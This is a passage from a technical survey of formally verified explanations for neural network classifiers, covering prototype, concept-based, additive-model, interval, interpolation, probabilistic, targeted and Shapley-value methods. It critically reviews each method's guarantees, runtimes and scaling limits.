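A latent explanation's guarantee applies to every image whose encoding meets the stated conditions. There is no perturbation radius, so these images can differ from the original by any amount. In the penguin example, the guarantee applies to all images with a royal-beak activation of exactly 8, a neck-patch activation of exactly 3 and no other activation above 3.

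It is difficult to know which images these are. The proof needs no verifier because it begins after the encoder, which contains nearly all of the network's layers. The check also considers latent vectors and activations that no image may produce. This cannot make a proof wrong, but it can make the explanation larger than necessary. It also means that a failed check is not a counterexample. For example, nobody has shown an image that produces the activations 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. Similarly, the finding that ten prototypes are rarely enough shows that ten rarely complete the proof, which is weaker than showing two real images with the same ten prototypes and different classes.

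The exact values are a greater limitation in practice. Changing a single pixel slightly will usually move an activation from 8 to, say, 7.99, and the guarantee no longer applies. Each fixed value removes one dimension from the set of images, so random noise almost always takes an image out of it. A pixel explanation also fixes exact values, but only for the pixels it contains, and every other pixel can change by up to ε. A latent explanation fixes values that usually depend on many pixels, so it does not identify any pixel that is free to change. Its region is a thin surface that passes through the image and may extend to very different pictures. Neither region contains the other, so comparing their sizes does not show which guarantee is stronger.

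The last layer often allows ranges of activations instead of exact values. With a₁, a₂ and a₃ at most 3, the emperor's lead is at most 66 − 10a₄. The prediction is therefore safe whenever the royal-beak activation is above 6.6, and the neck patch can have any activation up to 3. These looser conditions take no extra computation to check and describe a region with some thickness. But to connect them to small changes in the pixels, a verifier would have to prove that the encoder keeps the activations within those ranges, which is the heavy computation that the method avoids.

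Rounding causes a smaller problem. Soria and colleagues sometimes widen their bounds because they found that standard Python libraries make noticeable errors when computing distances. The wider bounds may lengthen the explanations.

### Named concepts

Prototypes have no names, and it is uncertain whether they correspond to anything a person would recognise. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use named concepts instead. They use the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to compute a direction in latent space for each word in a list of 150 to 300 concepts. A linear map to CLIP's latent space can extend the method to another classifier. A set of concepts is sufficient if erasing any combination of the others leaves the prediction unchanged; for one photograph of a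 ship, "harbour" alone is sufficient.

Testing every combination of 300 concepts is impossible, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never changes a prediction that still matches the original. Under this assumption, one run of the last layers with all other concepts erased is enough to test whether a set of concepts is sufficient. The assumption fails if two concepts cancel each other. Erasing both may then leave the prediction unchanged while erasing only one changes it, and the test would accept a set that is not sufficient. The paper supports the assumption with experiments but does not prove it.

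Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only complete erasure, not the continuous changes that the prototype bounds allow. The explanations are short and readable, but a single image can have many of them. For satellite images of lakes that one network misclassified as pasture, the method found an average of about 10,000 sufficient sets per image, so a user who sees only one learns little about the rest.

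### Minimum explanations for additive networks

The check on a prototype network is cheap because its last layer is a sum. A neural additive model (NAM) is a sum from the start:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each fᵢ is a small neural network that receives only one feature, and β is a constant. A classifier with two classes predicts one class if the score is at least zero and the other if it is negative. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use this structure in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* to find minimum explanations, which are infeasible to compute for ordinary networks of any size.

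Suppose the score is positive. Freeing feature i can lower it by at most

costᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − the lowest value of fᵢ between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε.

In a box-shaped region, the most that several features can lower the margin together is exactly the sum of the largest drops each can cause alone, because the worst value of one feature does not depend on the others. This does not hold under an ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ limit, which constrains the features jointly. For a box, the best strategy is therefore the one for linear classifiers, which frees the features with the smallest drops first until the margin runs out. If a sufficient explanation fixes a feature with a smaller drop and leaves one with a larger drop free, swapping the two reduces the total drop from the free features, so the explanation stays sufficient and keeps its size. Repeated swaps lead to the set that fixes the features with the largest drops,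 which is why this strategy gives a minimum explanation.

The most that each feature can lower the output is harder to compute than in a linear classifier, because each fᵢ can rise and fall many times within the range. The algorithm only needs to rank the features by this amount. For each feature, it keeps a lower and an upper limit on the minimum of fᵢ and uses a verifier to check whether fᵢ stays above the midpoint. Each check halves the interval. The process can run for all features in parallel, and it stops when the resulting intervals for the features' effects on the output no longer overlap. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the value of fᵢ there can also serve as the new upper limit, and in practice three calls per feature were often enough.

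A binary search then finds how many features can be free. With 23 features, this takes about five queries on the whole model instead of 23. In an arbitrary order, the same search could stop too early. In the four-feature example with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it would free feature 1, stop at feature 2 and miss that feature 3 can also be free. When the features are in order of cost, every feature after the stopping point costs at least as much as the one that did not fit. (The published pseudocode for this step returns the features to free as the explanation, instead of those to keep.)

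Additivity thus removes the search over sets of features, but checking even one set is still coNP-hard for NAMs with continuous features, as Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained*. If each feature has only a few possible values, a program can find a minimum explanation in polynomial time by trying every value in each small network. Polynomial time also suffices for continuous features if each fᵢ is a spline, a curve made of simple polynomials, instead of a neural network.

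### Results on tabular data

Bassan and colleagues tested NAMs on three datasets: tumour measurements with 30 features, loan applications with 20, and credit histories (FICO HELOC) with 23. Each feature's network has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons. They compared their algorithm with deletion, using α,β-CROWN for both. Each input had a limit of 600 seconds. The table gives the average number of fixed features and time over 50 inputs.

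| Dataset, ε | NAM algorithm | Deletion, by sensitivity | Deletion, in listed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer, 0.01 | 4.0, 36 s | 16.3, 637 s | 16.6, 635 s |
| CREDIT, 0.5 | 3.8, 133 s | 3.8, 408 s | 12.4, 474 s |
| FICO HELOC, 0.5 | 5.6, 318 s | 9.5, 250 s | 15.6, 146 s |

The paper reports substantial runtime gains overall, but on HELOC the NAM algorithm takes about one minute longer than deletion by sensitivity and almost three minutes longer than deletion in listed order. However, it reduces the explanation from 9.5 or 15.6 features to 5.6, which seems worth the extra time. The large difference in size on Breast Cancer is less informative because deletion's average time is above the limit, so most of its runs probably ended with untested features still counted as fixed. On CREDIT, deletion by sensitivity already gives explanations of almost the minimum size, and the NAM algorithm's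 gain is in speed.

People usually interpret a NAM by plotting each fᵢ from sampled points. To test whether sampling is reliable, Bassan and colleagues replaced every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The algorithm then took 5 to 7 seconds, but α,β-CROWN could confirm only 31% of the explanations on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC. Sampled explanations are therefore not safe to treat as proofs, though the plots may still be reliable. A thousand points describe a curve of one variable quite well but cannot cover 20 features that vary at the same time. A fairer test would sample each fᵢ separately and add up the lowest values, as the model's structure allows.

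Sorting the features takes longer when the values being compared are nearly equal. In an artificial test with two almost identical features, sorting took 7.6 seconds when their outputs differed by 0.1 and 36.6 seconds when they differed by 0.0000001. This increase is mild for a difference a million times smaller, and the trained models rarely needed such precision.

### What additive networks leave out

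The guarantee of a minimum explanation is for two classes. For more classes, Bassan and colleagues suggest treating the problem as one with two classes by comparing the winner with its strongest rival at each input. But the strongest rival can change from one input to the next, so the resulting score is no longer a sum over features. The example with two rivals in the section on FAME is an additive model for which the guarantee fails, because first freeing the feature that lowers the score least leads to {1, 2} instead of the minimum explanation {3}. The guarantee holds if the user asks for a separate explanation against each rival.

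A more basic limit is that a NAM cannot represent interactions between features. If skin tone changes a diagnosis only in combination with the shape of a lesion, no sum of separate functions can reproduce this, and training can only approximate it or leave it out. The explanation would be minimum and correct for the NAM, but the NAM might be a poor model of the task. The NAM was 69% accurate on HELOC, and Bassan and colleagues do not report an ordinary network's accuracy on the same data. The restriction also rules out using the approach on individual pixels of an image, because a pixel's contribution to identifying a digit or a traffic sign depends almost entirely on the pixels around it.

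## Wider regions, weaker guarantees and certified attributions (2023–2026)

A sufficient explanation, like a proof about a prototype network, covers only inputs that share its fixed values exactly. If the explanation of a loan decision fixes income at 41,250, it does not cover an otherwise identical applicant who earns 41,251. Several groups have therefore changed what the verifier has to prove.

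### Widening fixed values to intervals

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from a minimal explanation and replaces each fixed value with a set of values that includes it. In an inflated explanation, the prediction stays the same for every combination of values from these sets, whatever values the free features take, and no set can be enlarged on its own without losing this guarantee. The new verified region always contains the original one.

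Their example is a formula for grading students, with all marks from 0 to 10:

score = max(0.3 · quiz + 0.6 · exam + 0.1 · homework, project)

A score of at least 7 but less than 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project scores 8. Fixing the quiz and project marks is enough to guarantee the B. The project mark alone guarantees a score of at least 8, and full marks for the exam and homework would raise the weighted sum to only 8.5.

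The algorithm widens one feature at a time. It first uses the verifier to check whether the feature can extend to the end of its range. If not, it moves the limit in small steps and stops just before the first failure. With steps of 0.2, the quiz mark can rise to 6.6, because a mark of 6.8 with a perfect exam and homework would earn an A. It can also fall to 0. The project mark can then be anywhere from 7 to 8.8. The student now learns that any quiz mark up to 6.6 would have led to the same grade.

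Finding the minimal explanation takes four queries in this example, and widening it takes another 24. Smaller steps give more precise limits but need more queries. A binary search would find each limit to within a thousandth of the range in about ten queries.

Izza and colleagues tested the method only on random forests. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues later implemented it in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) for a network with 13 input features and 50 hidden neurons that predicts heart attack risk. Minimal explanations took 13 verifier calls and 0.08 seconds on average. Widening them raised this to 40 calls and 0.53 seconds, even with a strict limit on the number of attempts. The share of features that could vary at all rose from 38% to 79%.

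The quiz and project limits hardly affect each other, but features usually compete for the same margin. In the four-feature example at ε = 0.1, the explanation {2, 4} leaves 0.1 of the margin unused. If the algorithm widens feature 2 first, this feature can fall by almost 0.02. That uses up the whole 0.1, so feature 4 cannot fall at all. In the opposite order, feature 4 can fall by almost 0.067 and feature 2 cannot fall. (Both can rise freely, because this only increases the margin.)

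*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) addresses both the number of queries and the competition between features. Its first method, Onestep, replaces the small steps with one optimisation problem per limit. A mixed-integer solver finds the nearest value at which some allowed input changes class, and the method sets the limit just before it. The second method, Twostep, first gives each feature only a fraction of the range it could have, then widens all the ranges in a second pass. With a fraction of one half, both features in the example can fall, by about 0.015 and 0.017.

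They tested both methods on 12 tabular datasets, using networks with one hidden layer as wide as the input. The table shows results for seven of these datasets, with Twostep's fraction set to one quarter. Coverage is the average number of inputs in the dataset that satisfy an explanation, including the input it explains.

| Dataset | Features | Inputs | Onestep: coverage, time | Twostep: coverage, time |
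|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion | 4 | 748 | 149.6, 0.14 s | 157.8, 0.16 s |
| Banknotes | 4 | 1,372 | 25.2, 0.16 s | 33.3, 0.20 s |
| Diabetes | 8 | 768 | 7.4, 0.26 s | 8.9, 0.38 s |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 1.5, 0.34 s | 2.5, 0.52 s |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.0, 0.45 s | 1.0, 0.71 s |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 569 | 1.1, 1.70 s | 1.1, 3.02 s |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.0, 1.94 s | 4.02 s for the same 1.0 |

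The 72.6% gain reported in the abstract comes from the Glass dataset, where each explanation covers one more input. On all five datasets with 13 or more features, the widened explanations cover almost nothing except the input they explain. The fractions of data admitted by independent conditions multiply, so ten conditions that each admit half of the data would together admit about one input in a thousand. Rocha Filho and colleagues did not run the stepwise method of Izza and colleagues, so they support their claim to improve on it only by argument. A binary search would already remove most of the computation they criticise.

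### Conditions that relate several features

A region defined by intervals is a box, which fits a slanted decision boundary poorly. Labbaf and colleagues avoid boxes by using Craig interpolation, a technique from logic.

Labbaf and colleagues use Craig interpolants to produce what they call space explanations, which are conditions on the input features that are sufficient for the network's prediction. When two formulas A and B cannot both be true, a Craig interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only variables that appear in both. Here A fixes the input at its actual values, and B encodes the network and requires a different prediction. They contradict each other because the network makes the original prediction on this input. The only variables they share are the input features, so the interpolant is a condition on those features. The actual input meets this condition,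 and every input that meets it gets the same prediction.

The solver builds the interpolant from its proof that no counterexample exists. For linear constraints, such a proof multiplies inequalities by positive numbers and adds them up until they contradict each other. In the four-feature example, a counterexample has to satisfy

6δ₁ − 5δ₂ + 3δ₃ − 1.5δ₄ ≥ 1.

Fixing the input at its actual values implies that δ₁ ≤ 0, δ₂ ≥ 0, δ₃ ≤ 0 and δ₄ ≥ 0. Multiplying these by 6, 5, 3 and 1.5 and adding them up gives

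6δ₁ − 5δ₂ + 3δ₃ − 1.5δ₄ ≤ 0,

which contradicts the first inequality. The second one comes entirely from A, so it is an interpolant. It allows feature 1 to rise as long as feature 2 rises enough to compensate, which no set of separate intervals can express.

Other limits on the right-hand side also work if they keep the sum below 1, and the solver's rules differ in where they set this limit. In the example, a limit of 0 covers half of the box in which every feature can move by 0.1, and a limit of 0.5 covers 83% of it. A limit just below 1 covers 98% and reaches the decision boundary. The region of {1} has no volume in four dimensions.

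A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the proof has many cases and the interpolant combines many inequalities. The table gives the average number of inequalities and the average time per explanation, with the rules ordered from smallest region to largest. The obesity network has 15 features and three hidden layers with 40 neurons in total, and the MNIST network has one hidden layer of 200 neurons.

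| Rule | Heart attack | Obesity | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| strongest | 20, 0.03 s | 29, 0.30 s | 927, 9.2 s |
| strong | 51, 0.04 s | 46, 0.30 s | 209, 10.1 s |
| middle | 51, 0.04 s | 46, 0.34 s | 209, 10.3 s |
| weak | 51, 0.04 s | 46, 0.30 s | 209, 10.4 s |
| weakest | 198, 0.04 s | 64, 0.42 s | 67,331, 10.6 s |

The strongest rule is useless here because it leaves every feature at its actual value. Going from "strong" to "weak" enlarges the region without lengthening the formula much, so "weak" is the better of the two. Only the weakest rule makes the formula much longer.

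The solver can also drop inequalities that the proof does not need. When all the inequalities have to hold at once, dropping one makes the formula shorter and the region larger. For the heart-attack network, thorough reduction cut the "strong" formulas from 51 inequalities to about four, but raised the time from 0.04 to 17 seconds. On the other two networks, the reduction did not finish within the two hours allowed for a whole dataset.

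Because 209 inequalities over 784 pixels are too many to read easily, Labbaf and colleagues also let the user pick two features, hold the others at their actual values and plot the resulting condition. One plot links a high risk of heart attack to greater age and lower blood pressure. They write that some of these relations "intuitively resemble real-world phenomena", but doctors usually associate heart attacks with high blood pressure. The plot may therefore have exposed a flaw in the network or its data, which would be a good use of the method.

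Interpolation needs one solver call regardless of the number of features. Labbaf and colleagues compared it with VERIX on networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. As they enlarged MNIST images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, interpolation's runtime changed little, while VERIX's rose steeply. Extra layers slowed interpolation more than they slowed VERIX, because the general-purpose solver lacks the techniques of neural network verifiers. Labbaf and colleagues tested networks with up to 200 hidden neurons and left convolutional networks to future work.

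Regions found by interpolation and by intervals generally don't contain one another, but interpolation that starts from an interval explanation produced a strictly larger region. The combined method took a total of 2.5 seconds per explanation for the heart-attack network.

### Accepting a small share of counterexamples

A probabilistic explanation is a set of features that, when fixed, keeps the prediction the same on at least a chosen share of the region, usually written δ, instead of all of it. The share is weighted by how likely each input is. The examples below treat all inputs in the box as equally likely.

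In the four-feature example at ε = 0.1, freeing every feature preserves the prediction for 98.3% of the box, so the empty explanation is enough if the required share is 95%. If the required share is 99%, fixing feature 2 alone is enough, because it preserves the prediction for 99.99% of the inputs. An ordinary sufficient explanation would have to fix feature 3 or 4 as well.

The saving can be much larger with many features, because random changes mostly cancel out. For example, in a linear classifier with 784 equally important pixels, moving all of them in the worst direction might lower the score by ten times the margin. An ordinary explanation can then free only 78 pixels and must fix the other 706. But the prediction stays the same under more than 99.999% of random changes to all 784 pixels, so the probabilistic explanation fixes no pixels.

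In the same example, an attacker who moves all the pixels in the worst direction can easily change the prediction. A probabilistic explanation permits this as long as such inputs are rare. Most of the Anchors explanations that La Malfa and colleagues tested were not sufficient, even though they nearly always preserved the prediction on sampled inputs. A probabilistic explanation is therefore suitable if the concern is random noise, but not if someone may be choosing the input.

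Checking the share exactly is harder than answering an ordinary query because the verifier must measure how much of the region all the counterexamples occupy, rather than stop at the first one. Sampling takes much less computation but gives only statistical confidence. If 90 random inputs from the region all keep the prediction, the share is at least 95% with 99% confidence, however many features there are.

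The search is also less reliable. An ordinary sufficient explanation remains sufficient when more features are fixed, and *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes an equivalent definition based on this property as the core of most algorithms. Probabilistic explanations lack this property. Suppose that the prediction changes only when feature A is in the middle fifth of its range and feature B is outside the middle fifth of its own, and that A's actual value is in its middle fifth. With both features free, the prediction holds for 84% of inputs. Fixing A at its actual value lowers this to 20%, because the prediction then holds only when B is in its middle fifth.

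One pass of deletion no longer guarantees a minimal explanation. If the required share in this example is 80%, deletion can start with both features fixed, fail to free B, then free A and return {B}. But B could now be freed too, because the empty explanation reaches 84%.

### Ruling out one chosen class

The methods so far treat all wrong classes alike, although misreading a stop sign as "60 km/h" is far more dangerous than misreading it as "no passing". In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) introduce ViTaX, which lets the user choose the class to rule out. It looks for a set of features that can all change by up to ε, with the others fixed, while the lowest possible score of the predicted class stays above the highest possible score of the chosen class.

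ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly they affect the chosen class's score, most sensitive first. It then uses binary search to find how many features, starting from the top, can be freed before the proof fails. For an MNIST digit this takes about ten verifier calls. In the four-feature example, the proof succeeds for feature 1 but fails for features 1 and 2 together, so the result is {1}. Deletion in the same order would also free feature 3.

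ViTaX returns the features that are free to vary, so a smaller set means a smaller verified region. Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat a small set as an advantage, comparing ViTaX's average of 121 pixels on MNIST with 472 for VERIX, but the VERIX figure counts fixed pixels. VERIX leaves the other 312 free and rules out every wrong class, while ViTaX frees 121 and rules out one. The ViTaX result is still informative because it concerns the pixels most likely to produce the dangerous error, but it does not prove that the prediction stays the same, since a third class could win in that region.

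ViTaX took 12 seconds per MNIST digit and 47 per traffic sign, compared with 700 and 1,536 for VERIX. Most of the difference probably comes from ViTaX making about ten calls instead of hundreds. Its task is also easier, because it rules out only one class.

A tighter verifier enlarges the set of pixels proven able to vary. On a small MNIST network, an exact verifier took 31 seconds to prove that 130 pixels could vary, while a faster one that overestimates the possible scores took two seconds to prove it for 111. The faster verifier's set is smaller simply because it can prove less, contrary to Wang and colleagues' suggestion that it may find a more critical set.

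They also measured how the radius affects the number of free pixels and the runtime on five larger MNIST networks. The table gives averages over ten images.

| Network | Parameters | ε ≈ 0.10 | ε ≈ 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny | 10,738 | 270, 58.5 s | 69, 57.7 s |
| CNN | 15,634 | 476, 56.9 s | 238, 55.2 s |
| ResNet-Small | 173,850 | 463, 60.8 s | 177, 58.7 s |
| Inception | 490,954 | 125, 66.7 s | 55, 66.4 s |
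| ResNet-Large | 693,802 | 421, 63.7 s | 91, 61.8 s |

Doubling the radius at least halves the number of free pixels but barely affects the time, probably because the number of calls stays the same. When Bassan and colleagues ran deletion on merged networks, however, it took longer at a larger radius.

The results in the table may not be proofs. For these networks, Wang and colleagues used CP-Star, a method they contrast with deterministic solvers. On the small network, CP-Star accepted slightly larger sets than the exact verifier (130.3 pixels against 129.7). A sound method cannot do this on the same images, so CP-Star seems to have accepted at least one set that the exact verifier rejected.

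### Verified bounds on feature weights

Attribution methods give each feature a weight instead of dividing the features into fixed and free. *Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2023) introduced EVA, which computes these weights from verified bounds. EVA computes an upper bound on the rival classes' lead with every feature free, and again with one feature or patch fixed. The weight is the difference between the two bounds. In the four-feature example, fixing feature 1 lowers the bound from 0.55 to −0.05, so its weight is 0.6.

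EVA needs only one extra bound per feature. But in a deep network both bounds are too high by unknown amounts, so their difference may be larger or smaller than the feature's true effect. For large image networks, EVA also estimates the ranges in the first layers by sampling, so that part is no longer proven.

*Verified SHAP* bounds the weights themselves. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, compute Shapley values, the weights that SHAP normally estimates from samples. Let v(S) be the network's average output when the features in S have their actual values and the others come from background data. The Shapley value of feature i, out of n features, is

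φᵢ = Σ w(S) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so listing them all soon becomes impossible.

Boetius and colleagues apply branch and bound to the sets. Their algorithm starts with all the sets in one group and uses bound propagation to compute lower and upper bounds on how much adding feature i can change the output for any set in the group. Multiplying these by the group's total weight, which has a simple formula, gives bounds on φᵢ. The algorithm then splits the group into sets with and without some other feature, and repeats the bounding and splitting until the bounds on φᵢ are tight enough.

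For a network that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with input (1, 1) and background (0, 0), adding feature 1 changes the output by between 0 and 1, so φ₁ lies between 0 and 1. Splitting on feature 2 gives two cases. Adding feature 1 does not change the output when feature 2 is absent, and raises it by 1 when feature 2 is present. Each case has a weight of one half, so φ₁ is exactly 0.5.

To run bound propagation, the algorithm lets each feature vary continuously between its background value and its actual value, which can loosen the bounds. For a linear network the bounds are exact from the start, and for a ReLU network they become exact once each group lies within a linear piece.

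The table gives median times over ten inputs, with a limit of 600 seconds. The percentages are the largest possible error relative to the network's output, and a dash means the method ran out of time or memory.

| Dataset | Features | Listing all sets | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German Credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
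| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit Default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel Plates | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Listing all sets is faster than the new method up to 20 features. Beyond that, listing runs out of graphics memory, so a version that processes the sets in batches might handle more features. The new method's runtime depends on the network as well as the number of features. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it could not find tight bounds.

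The time needed for extra precision also varies. For a Mushroom network with eight tanh neurons instead of ReLUs, reaching an error of 10% took 19 seconds, 1% took 37 and 0.1% took 61, but computing the exact values took 670, so stopping at 0.1% is sensible there. A single run of a sampling method such as KernelSHAP is much faster, but gives no indication of its error. The verified values can be used to test such methods, and Boetius and colleagues used them to show that LeverageSHAP, a newer sampling method, is more accurate than KernelSHAP.

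The largest networks in their experiments include a traffic-sign classifier with about 16,600 ReLUs and a Mushroom network with 32,768 in one layer. For a smaller MNIST network with about 1,600 ReLUs, they divided an image of a handwritten 2 into 64 squares, which gives more than 10¹⁹ sets of squares, and computed the exact values in 34 seconds.

Much of this speed probably comes from using zero, or black, as the background value for every pixel, because a square that is already black stays the same whether or not it belongs to the set. The algorithm finished after 512 rounds of at most 4,096 splits each, about enough to list every combination of 21 squares.

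This choice also limits what the exact values mean. Every black square has a Shapley value of exactly zero, because replacing black with black changes nothing. Yet black pixels can matter to the prediction, as VERIX's explanation of a handwritten 2 showed. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the criticism of Shapley values but do not try to answer it. Their proof removes the sampling error, but the user still has to choose a background that suits the question.

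## How far the methods reach and how informative the explanations are

As of late 2026, the largest network with verified pixel explanations seems to be CNN-7, a convolutional classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs on which De Palma and colleagues tested FaVeX. Its images have at most 32 × 32 pixels, and its explanations are sufficient but not proved minimal. De Palma and colleagues report that earlier methods could compute provably minimal explanations for classifiers with 20 to 60 ReLUs. Huang and Marques-Silva's aircraft networks are larger, with 300 ReLUs, but have only five input features. Nobody seems to have published a verified explanation in terms of pixels or words for an ImageNet-scale classifier or a large language model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that VERIX+ does not yet scale to contemporary large models.

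### Small transformers

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words, and uses a mechanism called attention to determine how much information each token takes from the others. Wu and colleagues computed explanations for two transformers they had trained. One estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from images taken by a camera on its wing, and the other classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

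| Transformer | Radius | VERIX | VERIX+, binary search | VERIX+, QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 1% per pixel | 150.2 pixels, 749 s | 91.2 pixels, 378 s | 91.0 pixels, 405 s |
| Film reviews | 0.05 in embedding space | 20.0 tokens, 161 s | 15.0 tokens, 37 s | 15.0 tokens, 42 s |

In the review excerpt "one of the more intelligent children's movies to hit theaters this year", keeping "intelligent" and "movies" unchanged is enough to preserve the predicted sentiment. The proof covers replacing another word only if the new word's embedding is within 0.05 of the original word's, and very few words may be that close.

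The average of 15 tokens also makes reviews look easier to explain than they are, because Wu and colleagues left out every review whose explanation had 50 tokens or more. They did make the task harder by choosing reviews of more than 500 tokens.

### Attention, normalisation and large images

Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a layer multiplies it by itself. The product lies between 0 and 1, but an interval method that treats the two factors separately gives −1 to 1. Transformers also normalise their internal vectors by dividing by a standard deviation that changes with the input. Each such step adds error to the bounds, and the error accumulates over the dozens of layers in a large model.

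*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a paper from September 2026, describes a framework for any network without loops, including convolutional and residual ones. It replaces curved activation functions with linear bounds, which allows more architectures to be encoded but does not remove the loss of precision in a deep network.

Image size is a further problem. A typical ImageNet classifier takes 224 × 224 pixels, so deletion would need 50,176 verifier calls, one per pixel. If each call ran to a 60-second limit, one explanation would take about 35 days. Faster calls alone might not help much. Boumazouza and colleagues note that on ImageNet even robustly trained networks may have provably safe regions of only a few pixels, in which case the explanation would be nearly the whole image. Text has far fewer features, so the main obstacles for language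 models are probably the computation each proof takes and the looseness of its bounds.

### Proofs about part of a network

Some researchers avoid these obstacles by proving properties of only one part of a large network. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) explains a network that classifies 224 × 224 pixel images as cats, dogs or birds. The network's encoder reduces each image to 512 numbers between 0 and 1, and a linear layer computes the class scores from them. As with prototype networks, checking whether some of these numbers are sufficient for the prediction takes only weighted sums.

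The best of the three removal rules kept 354 of the 512 numbers on average and took a third of a second. A simpler rule kept 372 and took six milliseconds. These explanations are minimal for the last layer, but more than two thirds of the numbers still have to stay fixed. This is partly because the others may take any values from 0 to 1, including combinations that no image produces.

Hoarau and colleagues then use DeepLIFT, an attribution method, to turn the selected numbers into a heat map over the image. They describe the heat maps as having formal guarantees, but the proof applies only to the 512 numbers and does not show that the highlighted pixels are sufficient for the prediction.

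The closest attempt on a language model, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), also covers only part of the model. It verifies a circuit, a small set of connections that performs one task, in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The task is to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double.

Somani first had to change the model. He replaced the usual attention weights and activation function with piecewise-linear ones, removed all 25 normalisation steps, and replaced the attention in the circuit with a fixed program that selects tokens by their identity and position. Before he installed the program, the other changes had raised the model's prediction loss from 3.134 to 3.206. Removing normalisation accounted for only 0.009 of that increase.

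The final circuit has three connections. On all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, it chooses the same mark as a reference program and ignores irrelevant changes. Removing any one connection changes the choice on 640 of the prompts. The choice also stays the same if every coordinate of the last internal vector moves by up to 0.01. The whole check took 67 seconds.

Only the last property covers infinitely many cases, and it is easy to prove because the output layer is linear. The safe radius is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which in the four-feature example would be 1.0/15.5, or about 0.065. The other properties are exact checks of 1,280 separate prompts. The proof is about a model rebuilt for verification, and it does not identify which words of a prompt are sufficient for the answer. Even for a similar task, choosing between square and curly brackets, the extracted circuit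 was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads.

### Minimum explanations with interactions

Minimum explanations are now available for somewhat richer models than the additive networks described earlier, which cannot represent interactions between features. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study sums of small networks that may each receive several features. They prove that finding a minimum explanation for such models is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even when each small network receives at most a fixed number of features.

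The problem is easier if the features fall into small groups that do not interact with one another. The algorithm can then treat each group as one term of an additive model and still find a true minimum.

For other models, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter test that allows a free feature to take a different value in each small network. Suppose feature 2 enters two networks. The first outputs −2 when the feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and the second does the reverse. The total is 1 either way, so the feature can be free. The stricter test also considers the case where both networks output −2, which gives a total of −4, so it keeps the feature fixed. The resulting explanation is always sufficient but can be larger than necessary.

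On HELOC credit histories at ε = 0.1, the method for separate groups fixed 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for deletion in two orders. Deletion took around 3,000 seconds on average, so some of its runs may have ended with untested features still fixed. The model was 74% accurate, compared with 69% for the purely additive network that Bassan and colleagues tested. The stricter test did less well, giving smaller explanations than both deletion runs on only four of nine datasets. All nine datasets are tabular. The method had much more trouble finishing when groups contained up to six features.

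### Explanation size as a warning sign

Explanations may help detect wrong predictions even if nobody reads them. Wu and colleagues tested whether explanation size could do this, using 500 correctly and 500 incorrectly classified images from each of MNIST and the traffic-sign dataset. Size alone was competitive with the baseline, the network's confidence (the highest probability it assigns to any class). A nearest-neighbour classifier that used both, trained on 700 images and tested on 300, identified errors with 82% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on traffic signs.

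These accuracies do not measure how much size adds to confidence. The network had also misclassified half of the images, a far higher share than in normal use. On a network that is 94% accurate, a classifier that is right 82% of the time on both misclassified and correctly classified images would give more than three false warnings for every correct one.

In the second test, Wu and colleagues gave a digit classifier 300 MNIST digits and two kinds of unfamiliar image, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, which they cropped and converted to grey. A randomly chosen photograph had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit 93% of the time, and a randomly chosen traffic sign did 98% of the time. Explanation size separated the digits from both kinds of unfamiliar image better than the classifier's confidence did.

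This is an easy test, because photographs look very different from white digits on black, and a simple count of black pixels might separate them too. Some of the difference in size may also come from the perturbations. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, a black pixel can only become lighter, while a grey one can move both ways and so use more of the margin. Confidence comes with the prediction and needs no extra computation, whereas an explanation for this type of network takes about 42 seconds. Wu and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate a use of explanations, not to outperform the best detectors.

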